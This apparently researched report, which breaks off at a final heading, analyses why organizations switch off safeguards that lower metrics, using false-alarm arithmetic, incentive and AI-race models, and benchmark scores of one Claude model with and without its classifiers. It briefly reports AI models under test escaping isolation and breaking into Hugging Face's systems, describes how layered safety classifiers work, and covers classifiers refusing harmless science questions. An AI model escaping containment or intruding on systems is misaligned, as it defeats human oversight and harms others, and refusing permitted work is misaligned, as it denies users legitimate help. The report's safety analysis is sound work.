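# When safety features depress performance metrics and organizations switch them off

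## What a safeguard costs and how the cost reaches a metric

A safeguard is any device, software, rule or person meant to prevent or limit harm from a system. Examples include automatic brakes, smoke alarms, saw blade covers and filters that keep a chatbot from explaining how to culture a pathogen. Each safeguard takes money or time, or annoys people. When that burden affects a metric an organization cares about, people there sometimes weaken the safeguard or switch it off. This report examines when they do this, what happens as a result, and which rules make the practice less dangerous.

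In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking away. Uber had deactivated the car's factory-fitted emergency braking and, fearing false alarms, had programmed its own system to delay braking for one second, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, AI models the company was testing under reduced safeguards escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

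A metric is a number people use to judge a system, a team or a company, such as a benchmark score, miles driven or daily users. A false alarm occurs when a safeguard acts although there is no danger. A bypass is a deliberate act that stops a safeguard from working, temporarily or permanently. A compensating measure is a substitute protection used during a bypass, such as a watchman who walks the corridors while electricians repair the fire alarm.

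Safeguards lower metrics by causing false alarms, adding delay or computation, or removing an ability that is real but dangerous.

### Counting false alarms

Suppose an AI company receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. That means it blocks 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of its blocks are false alarms.

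Nothing is wrong with the filter in the ordinary sense. It decides 99% of all cases correctly. But harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by almost ten thousand to one, and a small error rate on a huge group swamps a high success rate on a tiny one. If $h$ is the harmful share of requests, $d$ the share of harmful requests that the filter catches and $f$ the share of harmless requests that it wrongly blocks, Bayes' theorem gives

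$$\text{share of blocks that are correct} = \frac{h\,d}{h\,d + (1-h)\,f}.$$

With $h$ at one in ten thousand, raising $d$ from 95% to a perfect 100% barely moves the result. Only $f$ matters much.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated what share of alarms would be real for software that watches computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a small office network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even if the detector misses nothing, only two thirds of its alarms are real at a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 records, and only around 2% are real at 1 in 1,000. Axelsson expected that at the higher rate a security officer would have learned to ignore the alarm altogether. He also mentions burglars' lore that the best time to get round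 a building's alarm is during the working day, when false alarms have made the staff lax. He says his figures for the number of intrusions were guesses, but the conclusion holds for any rare event. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, made the same argument about cars. Collisions are so uncommon that most warnings from even a sensitive, accurate system will be false, and drivers dislike false warnings.

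Real filters can do better than the 1% in the example. The AI company Anthropic screens traffic to its Claude models with classifiers, separate models that look for dangerous requests or answers and block them. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, blocking about 95% of those that would otherwise have worked, and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. At that rate, the wrongly blocked requests in the example would fall from 9,999 to about 3,800. The next version refused 0.05% of harmless queries. If it also caught 95% of the harmful requests, the example would have about 500 wrong blocks and 95 right ones, so about five in six blocks would still be mistakes.

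A designer can reduce a detector's false alarms by making it less sensitive, but it then misses more real cases. Reducing both kinds of error requires a better detector. Anthropic's newer system first runs a check on all traffic that takes very little compute because it uses signals the main model computes anyway. This check can be sensitive enough to raise more false alarms, because an exchange it flags goes to a stronger classifier instead of straight to a refusal.

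### Computing cost, lost ability and the benchmark

The same redesign also reduced the second kind of cost. The original classifiers added 23.7% to the computing bill, and the new version adds about 1%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper on the new system, that the original system's overhead and refusal rate had "limited the deployment viability" of that system, meaning a company might hesitate to run it.

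Better engineering can't remove the third cost, because it comes from the safeguard working as intended. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers that hand requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This handover is called a fallback. In a test mode that blocked such requests outright, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks. With the fallback running, Fable 5 does about as well on hacking tests as Opus 4.8, according to its system card, the document in which Anthropic reports the model's tests and safeguards. The underlying model is far better at hacking, but its score drops because Anthropic doesn't want the general public to have that skill.

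Whether a request is legitimate or dangerous can depend on who is asking. While cleaning up after the break-in of July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the attacker's logs. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands, because they could not tell a defender from an intruder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the team switched to a model it could run on its own machines, and adds that the episode is no argument against safety measures on hosted models. The episode does show that a simple count of false alarms can mislead, because it treats a refusal that a student can get past with a minute of rephrasing the same as one that comes in the middle of an emergency.

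Most benchmarks contain only harmless tasks. Suppose a model would solve 80% of the tasks in such a benchmark without a filter. If the filter wrongly blocks 1% of the tasks, easy and hard alike, and each block counts as a failure, the score falls to 79.2%. If a weaker model that solves 60% takes over the blocked tasks, the score is 79.8%. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how testers of Fable 5 had to choose between retrying a blocked prompt on Opus 4.8 and marking the task as failed. Neither scoring method gives the filter credit for the 95 harmful requests, since the benchmark contains none. A filter that caught no harmful requests would score the same as one that caught all of them, and the model would score higher with no filter.

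Even eight tenths of a point may be more than the gap between close competitors. False alarms also cluster in subjects close to the dangerous ones, so a chemistry benchmark score can fall far more than an average over all traffic would suggest.

### Four reasons for switching off

Much of the argument about disabled safeguards goes wrong because quite different decisions look alike from outside.

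One reason to switch off a safeguard is to measure what a system can do. If a filtered model fails a hacking test, it may be unable to hack, or the filter may have stopped it. A company that needs to know which has to let the model try without the filter. OpenAI gives this as its reason for the reduced safeguards in July 2026, saying it runs such tests to learn what its models can do and to decide which protections they need before release. Although the purpose is safety, the test itself is dangerous, so the main question is what measures compensate for the missing safeguard, and above all whether the test environment contains the model.

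Sometimes a safeguard is switched off specifically to improve a metric. Microsoft, for example, tells computer game players on a support page that they can gain speed by turning off two Windows features, including a protection called memory integrity, and turn them back on when they finish playing. It warns that the computer may be vulnerable in the meantime. Few people would object to this, because the player who gets the faster game also bears the risk, whereas a company that switches off a safeguard to win a comparison usually puts the risk on somebody else.

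Organizations also switch off or turn down safeguards to please users or managers who find them annoying. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's classifiers to be cautious and said at launch that they would catch some harmless requests, although they stepped in during fewer than 5% of sessions. (A session can hold many requests, so that figure can't be compared with the 0.05% above.) The company later announced that it was adjusting the biology and hacking classifiers to trigger less often on harmless requests, in a statement that the blogger Zvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In the same statement, Anthropic apologized for hiding another set of safeguards from users. It had hidden them so that they could be aimed more narrowly and produce few false alarms, which it now called the wrong trade-off. Visible safeguards are easier to work around, so Anthropic expected more false alarms for a while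 after making these visible. It reported that the successor model, Fable 5.1, had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though its classifiers still blocked some harmless uses on purpose. Users see fewer refusals whether a classifier has become more accurate or just less sensitive, so only tests on harmful requests can show which has happened.

An organization can also leave a safeguard running for nearly everyone but exempt one customer, team or type of traffic. Alongside Fable 5, Anthropic offered selected cyber defenders and infrastructure companies the same underlying model, under the name Claude Mythos 5, with the hacking safeguards lifted. Anthropic declared this exemption and had a list of who received it. An exemption that nobody has written down, or whose reason no longer applies, is much harder to spot because the safeguard appears to be on.

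These motives can mix. A test that began as a measurement produces a high score, and a high score is tempting to publish.

### When removal is right

Some safeguards are worth removing. In 2025 Canonical, which publishes the Ubuntu operating system, removed a protection against Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit the way processors guess ahead to save time. The protection was in the software that runs computations on Intel's graphics chips, and removing it improved performance by 20%. The security teams at Intel and Canonical agreed that the kernel, the core of the operating system, already guarded against the same attack. Anyone running a modified kernel without that guard would get a warning. The security expert Bruce Schneier endorsed the trade in *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (2025).

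To judge such a decision, one has to know how much harm the safeguard prevents, how much harm its false alarms do, and what else would catch the same danger. For the filter in the worked example, let $L$ be the average damage from a harmful request that gets through and $c$ the average damage from wrongly blocking a harmless one. Leaving computing costs aside, the filter is worth having if $95L > 9{,}999c$, that is, if a harmful request does more than about 105 times the damage of a wrongful refusal. Instructions that help someone make a weapon easily meet that threshold, but mild rudeness may not. If a second safeguard would stop 90 of the 95 harmful requests anyway, the filter stops only five more, and the threshold rises to about 2,000 times. Ubuntu's removal rests on that kind of reasoning. In Uber's Tempe case, by contrast, the NTSB found that the company had deactivated the factory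 braking system "without replacing" its full capabilities.

A safeguard with too many false alarms can make people less safe. According to the human-factors paper *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect …*, designers tend to set alarms to go off early because they assume that a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, but operators who hear too many false alarms start to ignore the machine. The paper cites Sorkin and Woods (1985), who showed that a person and an automatic detector together may do better than the person alone only when the false alarm rate is fairly low. So $d$ in the formula depends on whether anyone still responds to the device, as well as on the device itself.

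False alarms produce complaints, delays and lost points that can be counted within days, but prevented harm is harder to observe because it consists of events that did not happen. An organization that relies on what it can readily count will tend to undervalue its safeguards, even if everyone in it is honest.

### What the evidence can show

No single kind of evidence settles how often organizations make this mistake. Economic theory can show that certain incentives would lead a sensible person to neglect safety, but not how common those incentives are. Benchmark comparisons of one model with its safeguards on and off measure very precisely how much the safeguards lower performance but, for the reason given above, usually leave out their benefit. Product experiments, in which a company gives randomly chosen users a different version, are good evidence of how a change affects the metric over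 a few weeks. However, they miss most rare or slow harms, and outsiders usually learn the results only through leaks and lawsuits. Surveys can uncover everyday bypasses after which nothing went wrong, if people admit to them. Incident reports by AI companies draw on logs that nobody else has, but each company chooses what to publish about itself.

Accident investigations give the fullest account of how a decision led to a death, but they have a selection problem. Congress has given the NTSB a mandate to investigate transportation accidents, but not uneventful drives in cars with their emergency braking off. Suppose ten accidents each happened at a site where someone had bypassed a safeguard. If twenty sites had such a bypass, half of them had an accident and the practice is reckless. If 100,000 did, the rate is one in 10,000, which might be no higher than at sites that left everything switched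 on. The ten accident reports would be the same in both cases. They can establish that a bypass contributed to a particular accident, and often how, but estimating the risk of bypassing also requires a count of the sites that bypassed a safeguard and had no accident.

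## Theory: why rewarding measured output crowds out safety

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) developed the standard economic model of jobs in which employers reward only the work that is easy to measure, though they want other work done too. They wanted to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even where good measures of output exist. In two of their examples, teachers paid according to test scores may neglect whatever the test leaves out, and factory workers on piece rates may abuse the machines. A test-car programme that rewards miles driven, as Uber's did, creates a similar problem.

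### The multitask model

A worker divides effort between output, $t_1$, and safety, $t_2$. The employer sees only a noisy measure of each, $x_i = t_i + \varepsilon_i$, where the error $\varepsilon_i$ has variance $\sigma_i^2$. Pay consists of a fixed wage $\beta$ plus a rate for each measure:

$$w = \beta + \alpha_1 x_1 + \alpha_2 x_2.$$

The worker dislikes effort beyond some point, and dislikes pay that depends on luck. If the two errors are independent, the job is worth

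$$\beta + \alpha_1 t_1 + \alpha_2 t_2 - C(t_1,t_2) - \tfrac{r}{2}\left(\alpha_1^2\sigma_1^2 + \alpha_2^2\sigma_2^2\right)$$

to the worker, where $C$ is the cost of effort and $r$ measures the dislike of risk.

The two efforts are perfect substitutes if $C$ depends only on their sum, so that an hour of either task is equally tiring. Suppose a worker is content to work eight hours a day, and a day of $T$ hours costs the worker $(T-8)^2/2$ dollars in fatigue or boredom. Each hour spent on production makes one unit of output. On a fixed wage, the worker stays eight hours and doesn't care how to divide them between the tasks, so the employer can ask for six hours of production and two of safety checks.

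Now the employer adds \$2 per unit of output. Six hours of output earn a bonus of \$12, seven earn \$14 and eight earn \$16. All three are equally tiring, so the worker stops doing safety checks. The worker also stays two hours longer, until the fatigue of a little more work cancels the \$2 rate. A smaller bonus reduces the extra time, to six minutes at ten cents a unit, but the worker still does no checks.

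Paying for safety as well helps only if the rates match. At \$2 an hour for output and \$1 for safety, a worker still gains a dollar for every hour moved from safety to output. Matching the rates is expensive when the safety measure is noisy, because the employer has to compensate the worker for the risk. With $r = 0.01$ and a standard deviation of 5 hours in the safety measure, a \$2 rate on safety costs 50 cents in compensation. With a standard deviation of 100 hours, it costs \$200. An employer who judges safety by the accident record is closer to the second case, since a careless worker can easily go years without an accident.

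One remedy is to weaken the reward on output. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if a job is worthless without its unmeasured part, the best contract of this form has no bonus at all, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. The fixed wage still buys some care because people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus for it. When the efforts are only partial substitutes and safety is unmeasurable, the best rate on output is

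$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}.$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of one more hour of output and one more hour of safety, and the subscripts on $C$ mark second derivatives. The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is the amount of safety effort the worker drops for each extra hour of output. Suppose the output measure is perfect, an hour of output is worth \$10, and an hour of safety is worth \$30. The best rate is \$4 if the worker drops a fifth of an hour of safety per hour of output, and zero if the worker drops a third. The ratio can also be negative, for instance where a clean workshop is both safer and faster. A bonus on output then improves safety too.

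Another remedy is to give one person the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another person the tasks that are hard to measure, with weak incentives. This is an argument for a safety team whose pay doesn't depend on the launch date. Dividing the tasks doesn't work everywhere, because in many jobs the same person can always work faster by being less careful. Employers can also forbid activities that tempt workers away from the hard-to-measure tasks, and Holmstrom and Milgrom think much bureaucratic rigidity is a sensible response to work that is hard to measure.

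All of these remedies depend on the employer wanting safety. If the harm falls on strangers, the employer may be happy with the ten-hour day and no checks.

### A test in Chinese factories

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, tested the prediction on 126 workers at five factories in Fujian province, whose jobs included packing GPS attachments and assembling clock parts. The factories recorded how much each worker made, but inspected at most 5% of the products and didn't trace defects to individuals. The economists hired inspectors to secretly check every unit. After a baseline period, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for each unit above an hourly target, while the rest received a letter that only thanked them for their hard work. Then the groups swapped. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment.

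Output was about 16% higher with the bonus than with the thank-you letter, and the defect rate was 72% higher by the economists' main estimate. The increase in defects came from workers normally paid a flat hourly wage, whose defect rate rose by 97% on the same kind of estimate. Workers already on piece rates produced only about 4% more, with no significant change in defects, perhaps because they were already working near their limit.

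These percentages probably overstate the loss of quality. A quarter of the hourly records contained no defects, so the economists had to add a tiny number to every defect rate before taking logarithms, which exaggerates a change from no defects to one. They report that the results don't depend on the number they added. But the raw averages for flat-wage workers show a smaller change, from 2.4% of possible defects with the thank-you letter to 3.2% with the bonus, a rise of about a third. Workers shifted effort in the direction the model predicts, but they still took some care, whereas in the model care falls to zero when care and output are perfect substitutes. Output rose even after subtracting the defects. A clock factory might accept more defects in return for that extra output, but a brake manufacturer should not.

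Earlier studies had found weak effects or none, and Hong and colleagues think this is because workers in most of them knew that their employer could see the quality of their work. In an earlier experiment at one of the same factories, managers could observe the quality of the work, and a bonus for quantity did not lower quality. If that explanation is right, an employer who can't tie pay to safety can still protect it by monitoring it. Hong and colleagues' own experiment covered only a few days in each factory, and it studied defects such as badly packed clocks rather than disabled alarms.

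### How standards slip without a decision

The bonus changed behaviour within a day, but many safeguards weaken over years in which nobody's pay changes. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) pictured work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. The company goes broke past the first, the staff have more work than they will accept past the second, and an accident may happen past the third, the safety boundary. People constantly vary how they do their jobs, which Rasmussen compares to the jostling of molecules in a gas. Pressure from managers to cut costs and workers' search for less effort both move the work toward the safety boundary. A safety campaign counters these pressures only while it lasts.

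Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. Extra equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had made the ship less stable, and a new route and time pressure had changed how the crew docked. People in separate departments and companies had made these choices. Each was trying to run one part of the business economically, and none could easily see the whole.

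Backup safeguards make the drift harder to notice. Suppose a plant has ten dangerous faults a year and three independent safeguards, each of which stops 90% of the faults that reach it. The plant can expect one accident every hundred years. If one department switches off its safeguard, that becomes one every ten years, but about nine years in ten will still pass without an accident. If a second department does the same, unaware of the first, the plant can expect an accident every year. Neither department saw anything go wrong when it made its change. Rasmussen concludes that layered defences tend to decay when cost pressure dominates. He recommends making the boundaries visible, because people tend to use up any extra safety margin they are given.

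His evidence comes largely from disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, so it has the selection problem of all accident investigations. A boundary is also hard to locate before somebody crosses it.

In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains what people may be thinking while a standard slips. Her main case is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. O-rings, the rubber seals in its booster rockets, had been damaged on earlier flights. The records showed people following the rules, though Vaughan had expected to find managers who knowingly broke them, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

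She calls the process the normalization of deviance. Engineers found damage outside the expected range and officially acknowledged a possible danger. They reviewed the evidence, often made a repair, and formally accepted the remaining risk. After the shuttle returned safely, they compared any new damage with what they had accepted last time, not with the original standard. A flight with less damage seemed to show that a repair had worked, an odd result looked like a one-off, and damage that recurred often enough came to be seen as normal. Senior reviewers depended on the project engineers for their information, so the formal reviews approved the new standard without catching that it had slipped.

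Learning from experience is usually sensible, and some exceptions are harmless, but a safe return is limited evidence that an exception was safe. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before *Challenger* was lost. Even if each of those flights had carried a one-in-twenty chance of disaster, there would have been a 29% chance that all 24 returned safely.

Vaughan thinks NASA cared about safety. It stopped flights for problems it recognized as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but its schedule and budget didn't allow a full study of damage that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* was lost after foam from its fuel tank struck a wing, and foam had come loose on many earlier flights. Vaughan, who worked on the accident investigation, found much the same pattern. If she is right, changing the bonuses would help only partly, because people who believe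 a practice is safe don't think they are trading safety for anything.

### Racing against rivals

Both of these accounts concern what happens inside an organization, but competition between organizations can produce the same result even if each of them measures safety perfectly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score $c - s$ wins. Its project succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets $1-e$, where $e$ stands for enmity, so at $e=1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

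Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$. But the team already wins with probability $1/n$, and in that case it has made its own project more dangerous, at a cost of $\varepsilon/n$. The race settles where the gain equals the loss:

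$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams, more enmity and smaller differences in capability all make the winner less safe.

The model's more surprising result concerns information. With $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
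| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader who sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. Adding teams can make disaster less likely. If each team knows only its own capability and $\mu$ is 10, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

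The information result may not hold in a longer race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose their speed over time under a shared risk of disaster. In that model, hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace, and a high enough risk rules out racing altogether. Neither the earlier result nor this one concerns hidden information about safeguards, so neither is an argument against making companies disclose their safeguards.

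A bigger objection is that the 2013 model has no liability. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster hurts all firms equally in it, whoever caused it. That may fit a catastrophe that kills everyone, but after a smaller accident a court can make the responsible company pay. Suppose the team that causes a disaster loses an additional amount $L$. Repeating the calculation for teams that know nobody's capability gives

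$$s = \frac{L + \mu(1+L)/n}{e+L}.$$

With five teams, $\mu=2$ and $e=1$, a penalty as large as the prize ($L=1$) cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 10%. In practice the penalty can't exceed what the company owns, and it shrinks further if victims can't prove who harmed them.

Customers can also change the result, because hospitals and banks may pay more for a system they trust. The score $c-s$ leaves this out. Safety can only lower it, much as a filter can only lower results on a benchmark of harmless tasks. If customer demand restores half of the score lost to safety, the score becomes $c - s/2$, and the chance of disaster in the same five-team example drops from 60% to 20%. Reputation could have a similar effect on companies that release many products, although the model has only one race. This works only if buyers can tell whether a product is safe or has avoided accidents by luck.

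An experiment gives some reason to doubt that private penalties are enough. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more immediately. Unsafe choices increased the player's own risk of a setback if that player won or tied. Players often chose unsafe development even when the maximum risk was 90%, and raising it from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, contrary to the researchers' prediction. In a later, exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and falling behind seemed to have the same effect. A game between strangers is weak evidence about companies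 with lawyers and boards. Some AI companies, however, have rules that let them relax safeguards if rivals lack them.

### What evidence could contradict these theories

Almost any accident report will contain a deadline and a shortcut, so finding both proves little.

If the multitask model is right, bypasses should increase soon after an employer raises the reward for output, especially among people who used to earn a flat wage. The increase should be much smaller where managers can see whether the safeguard is on. The model would be weakened if plants with large production bonuses bypassed safeguards no more often than similar plants that pay fixed wages. Rasmussen's account implies that bypasses accumulate and last longer during quiet years, even when pay stays the same. That account would be weakened if the number of bypasses held steady while cost pressure grew.

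Vaughan's account of a particular case can be tested against the documents. If it is right, approvals should cite the previous exception more often than the original limit, and the people who signed them should have believed the risk was acceptable. Messages showing that managers thought the danger was serious and went ahead anyway would point to a deliberate trade-off instead.

In the race model with public information, a leader cuts safety when a rival is close and keeps it when the lead is large. A company that relaxes its safeguards while far ahead probably has another reason, such as user complaints. But a company that keeps an expensive safeguard while rivals overtake it is a counterexample to the model, unless liability or its customers make the safeguard financially worthwhile.

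## Benchmark comparisons: the same AI model scored with safeguards on and off

Comparing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, gives an unusually direct measure of how much safeguards lower benchmark scores. Fable 5 has the full set of safeguards, and Mythos 5 has some of them lifted. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), they share the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so any difference between their scores comes from the safeguards or from chance.

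### From a flagged request to a score

Fable 5's hacking safeguards work in two stages, like Anthropic's redesigned classifiers. A check that uses little compute runs on all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, and the two results together determine whether an exchange is blocked. Other classifiers screen for biology and chemistry, work on building rival frontier models, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

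When Fable 5's safeguards block a request in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Developers who use the model through its programming interface (API) get a refusal with a reason, unless they have turned on the fallback. Most independent testers used the API, so they had to choose whether to turn it on.

Safeguards can block a model late in a task. ExploitBench tests whether a model can attack the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts at it, but on average only after 27 turns. LatchBio, which makes biology benchmarks, found a similar pattern with the successor model, Fable 5.1. On several of its benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had started its analysis, and the median such refusal came after four commands. When a task is blocked partway through, a weaker model takes over if the fallback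 is on; otherwise the work is lost.

A tester can count every refusal as a failure, which shows what customers get without the fallback, or accept Opus 4.8's answers, which shows what they get with it. Some testers drop the affected tasks and score the rest. This comes closest to measuring the underlying model, but only on tasks that don't trigger the classifiers, and those tasks may be easier or harder than the others.

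Any of these methods requires knowing when a classifier was triggered. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs. For the first days after launch, users could not see any trace of the hidden safeguards, for which Anthropic later apologized. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the software developer Ready (2026) quoted the original system card, which described how Anthropic was quietly making Fable 5 less effective on requests about building frontier models, by methods such as changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or slightly adjusting its weights. A benchmark of such tasks would have measured a deliberately weakened model without the tester knowing. Anthropic estimated that 0.03% of developers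 were affected, and by June 11 it had replaced the hidden safeguards with a visible fallback.

### How far the scores moved

Vals AI, which ranks models on business and academic tests, published scores under two of these methods. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the API refused so many questions, especially on biology and hacking, that the testers turned on the fallback. They did the same for the model's successor, according to *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

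| Test | Model | Counting fallback answers | Counting them as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Fable 5 | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Vals Index (overall score) | Fable 5 | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| SRE Bench | Fable 5.1 | 22.90% | 10.69% |

On GPQA Diamond, the choice of method moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. The two scores imply that it refused between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions, because Opus 4.8 must have correctly answered 37.6% in its place and Fable 5 got 55.56% right itself. Very few of the refused questions can have been dangerous, since GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions for graduate students in biology, chemistry and physics.

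The overall Vals Index fell by only 0.22 points. If GPQA had counted for even 1% of the index, its drop alone would have lowered the index by more than that. An overall score can therefore stay high while the model is nearly useless in a subject such as chemistry, and a chemist who chose a model by the index would find this out only after using it.

A single run on SRE Bench can produce several different scores. Fable 5.1 needed help from a fallback model on 195 of the 262 tasks. The percentages imply that it solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone (42%), and that 32 of the 195 assisted tasks succeeded (16%). A tester could correctly report 42% for the tasks handled alone, 22.9% for all successes across the 262 tasks, or 10.7% for unassisted successes across the same 262. The model might not score 42% without classifiers, because the flagged tasks may be harder.

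The cleanest comparison is in the system card's Terminal-Bench 2.1 results. Anthropic ran each of 89 tasks five times. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a classifier triggered a refusal and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. If Anthropic had counted those trials as failures, Fable 5 could have scored at most 79.1%, less than the older Opus 4.8.

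The 3.7-point loss is larger than one might expect. Opus 4.8 scores 5.3 points lower overall, so handing it a random fifth of the trials should lower the score by only about 1.1 points. Perhaps Mythos 5's lead is greatest on tasks that resemble hacking, which are the ones the classifiers flag. Switching models mid-task may also hurt performance. Some of the gap could be chance, since a score based on 445 trials can easily be off by a point or two.

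The safeguards barely lowered scores on tests further from the dangerous subjects. Fable 5 trailed Mythos 5 by half a point on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and by 0.3 points on a harder version. The two tied on a test of operating a computer.

The evidence from Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks with checkable results, is more mixed. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and Opus 4.8 took those over. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it finished alone, compared with 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The pass rate on the tasks Opus 4.8 took over was 17.6%. Fable 5's combined score was 22.0%, 1.8 points behind GPT-5.5. With 35% of tasks diverted, the combined score should have been about 21%, so the testers may have grouped some tasks differently. Fable 5 trailed GPT-5.5 by a point even on the tasks it finished alone, so the safeguards explain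 only part of the deficit.

Before the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 with the fallback on and published a blended score of 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, about five points ahead of GPT-5.5. The fallback sent about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, to Opus 4.8. If those had counted as failures, the lead might have disappeared. The fallback rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects, and 2% on GDPval-AA, a test of office work. Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions describes ordinary use, which involves fewer graduate-level science questions than benchmarks do.

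### Which version a published score describes

Anthropic's system card states for each test whether the score belongs to Mythos 5, "without safeguards", or to Fable 5, with them. That is good practice, but only four benchmarks in the card's summary table have scores for both versions on the same tasks. GPQA Diamond has only a Mythos 5 score, 94.1%, and the office-work test has only a Fable 5 score. Anthropic reports no separate Fable 5 result for ProgramBench, which asks a model to rebuild a program from its compiled file, because the classifiers block that kind of work.

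There are good reasons to publish scores from a version the public can't use. Anyone assessing danger needs to know what the model can do if somebody steals its weights or gets past its classifiers. Anthropic thinks a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting at the model's unprotected biology skills, for example by theft. A Fable 5 score wouldn't measure that risk. Companies run hacking tests with safeguards off for the same reason. A score for the bare model also stays valid when the company retunes its classifiers, whereas a score with safeguards on needs a date.

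The case against publishing scores with safeguards off is that customers may buy a model that performs differently from the one they read about. Heloir Yan objects in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that nobody can buy the fully unguarded model, because each access programme lifts some safeguards and keeps others. This is a weak objection to the hacking scores, since Anthropic says they reflect what its vetted cybersecurity partners can use. It is much stronger for GPQA, because someone who builds a chemistry product on Fable 5 without the fallback would get something like Vals AI's 55.56%, not the card's 94.1%.

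A company that has tested a model with safeguards on and off could publish both scores with little extra effort, and some proposals would require AI developers to do so.

Labels showing whether safeguards were on matter most when a company compares one of its models with the next. In Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September 2026 launch announcement, Fable 5.1 scores 31.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, and Fable 5 scores 17.1%. According to a note under the table, Fable 5 got a zero on every task where its safeguards intervened, while a fallback model finished such tasks for Fable 5.1. Some of the 14-point improvement may therefore come from the change in scoring. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the next model, reports scores with safeguards on unless marked otherwise. Its rows for hacking and protein design give results for Mythos 5.2 instead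 of Fable 5.2, and for another model "without safeguards".

Another safeguard kept Fable 5 off one leaderboard. Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days so it could look for misuse. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, didn't want to hand over its secret questions, so it declined to run its verified tests.

### Withdrawal in June 2026

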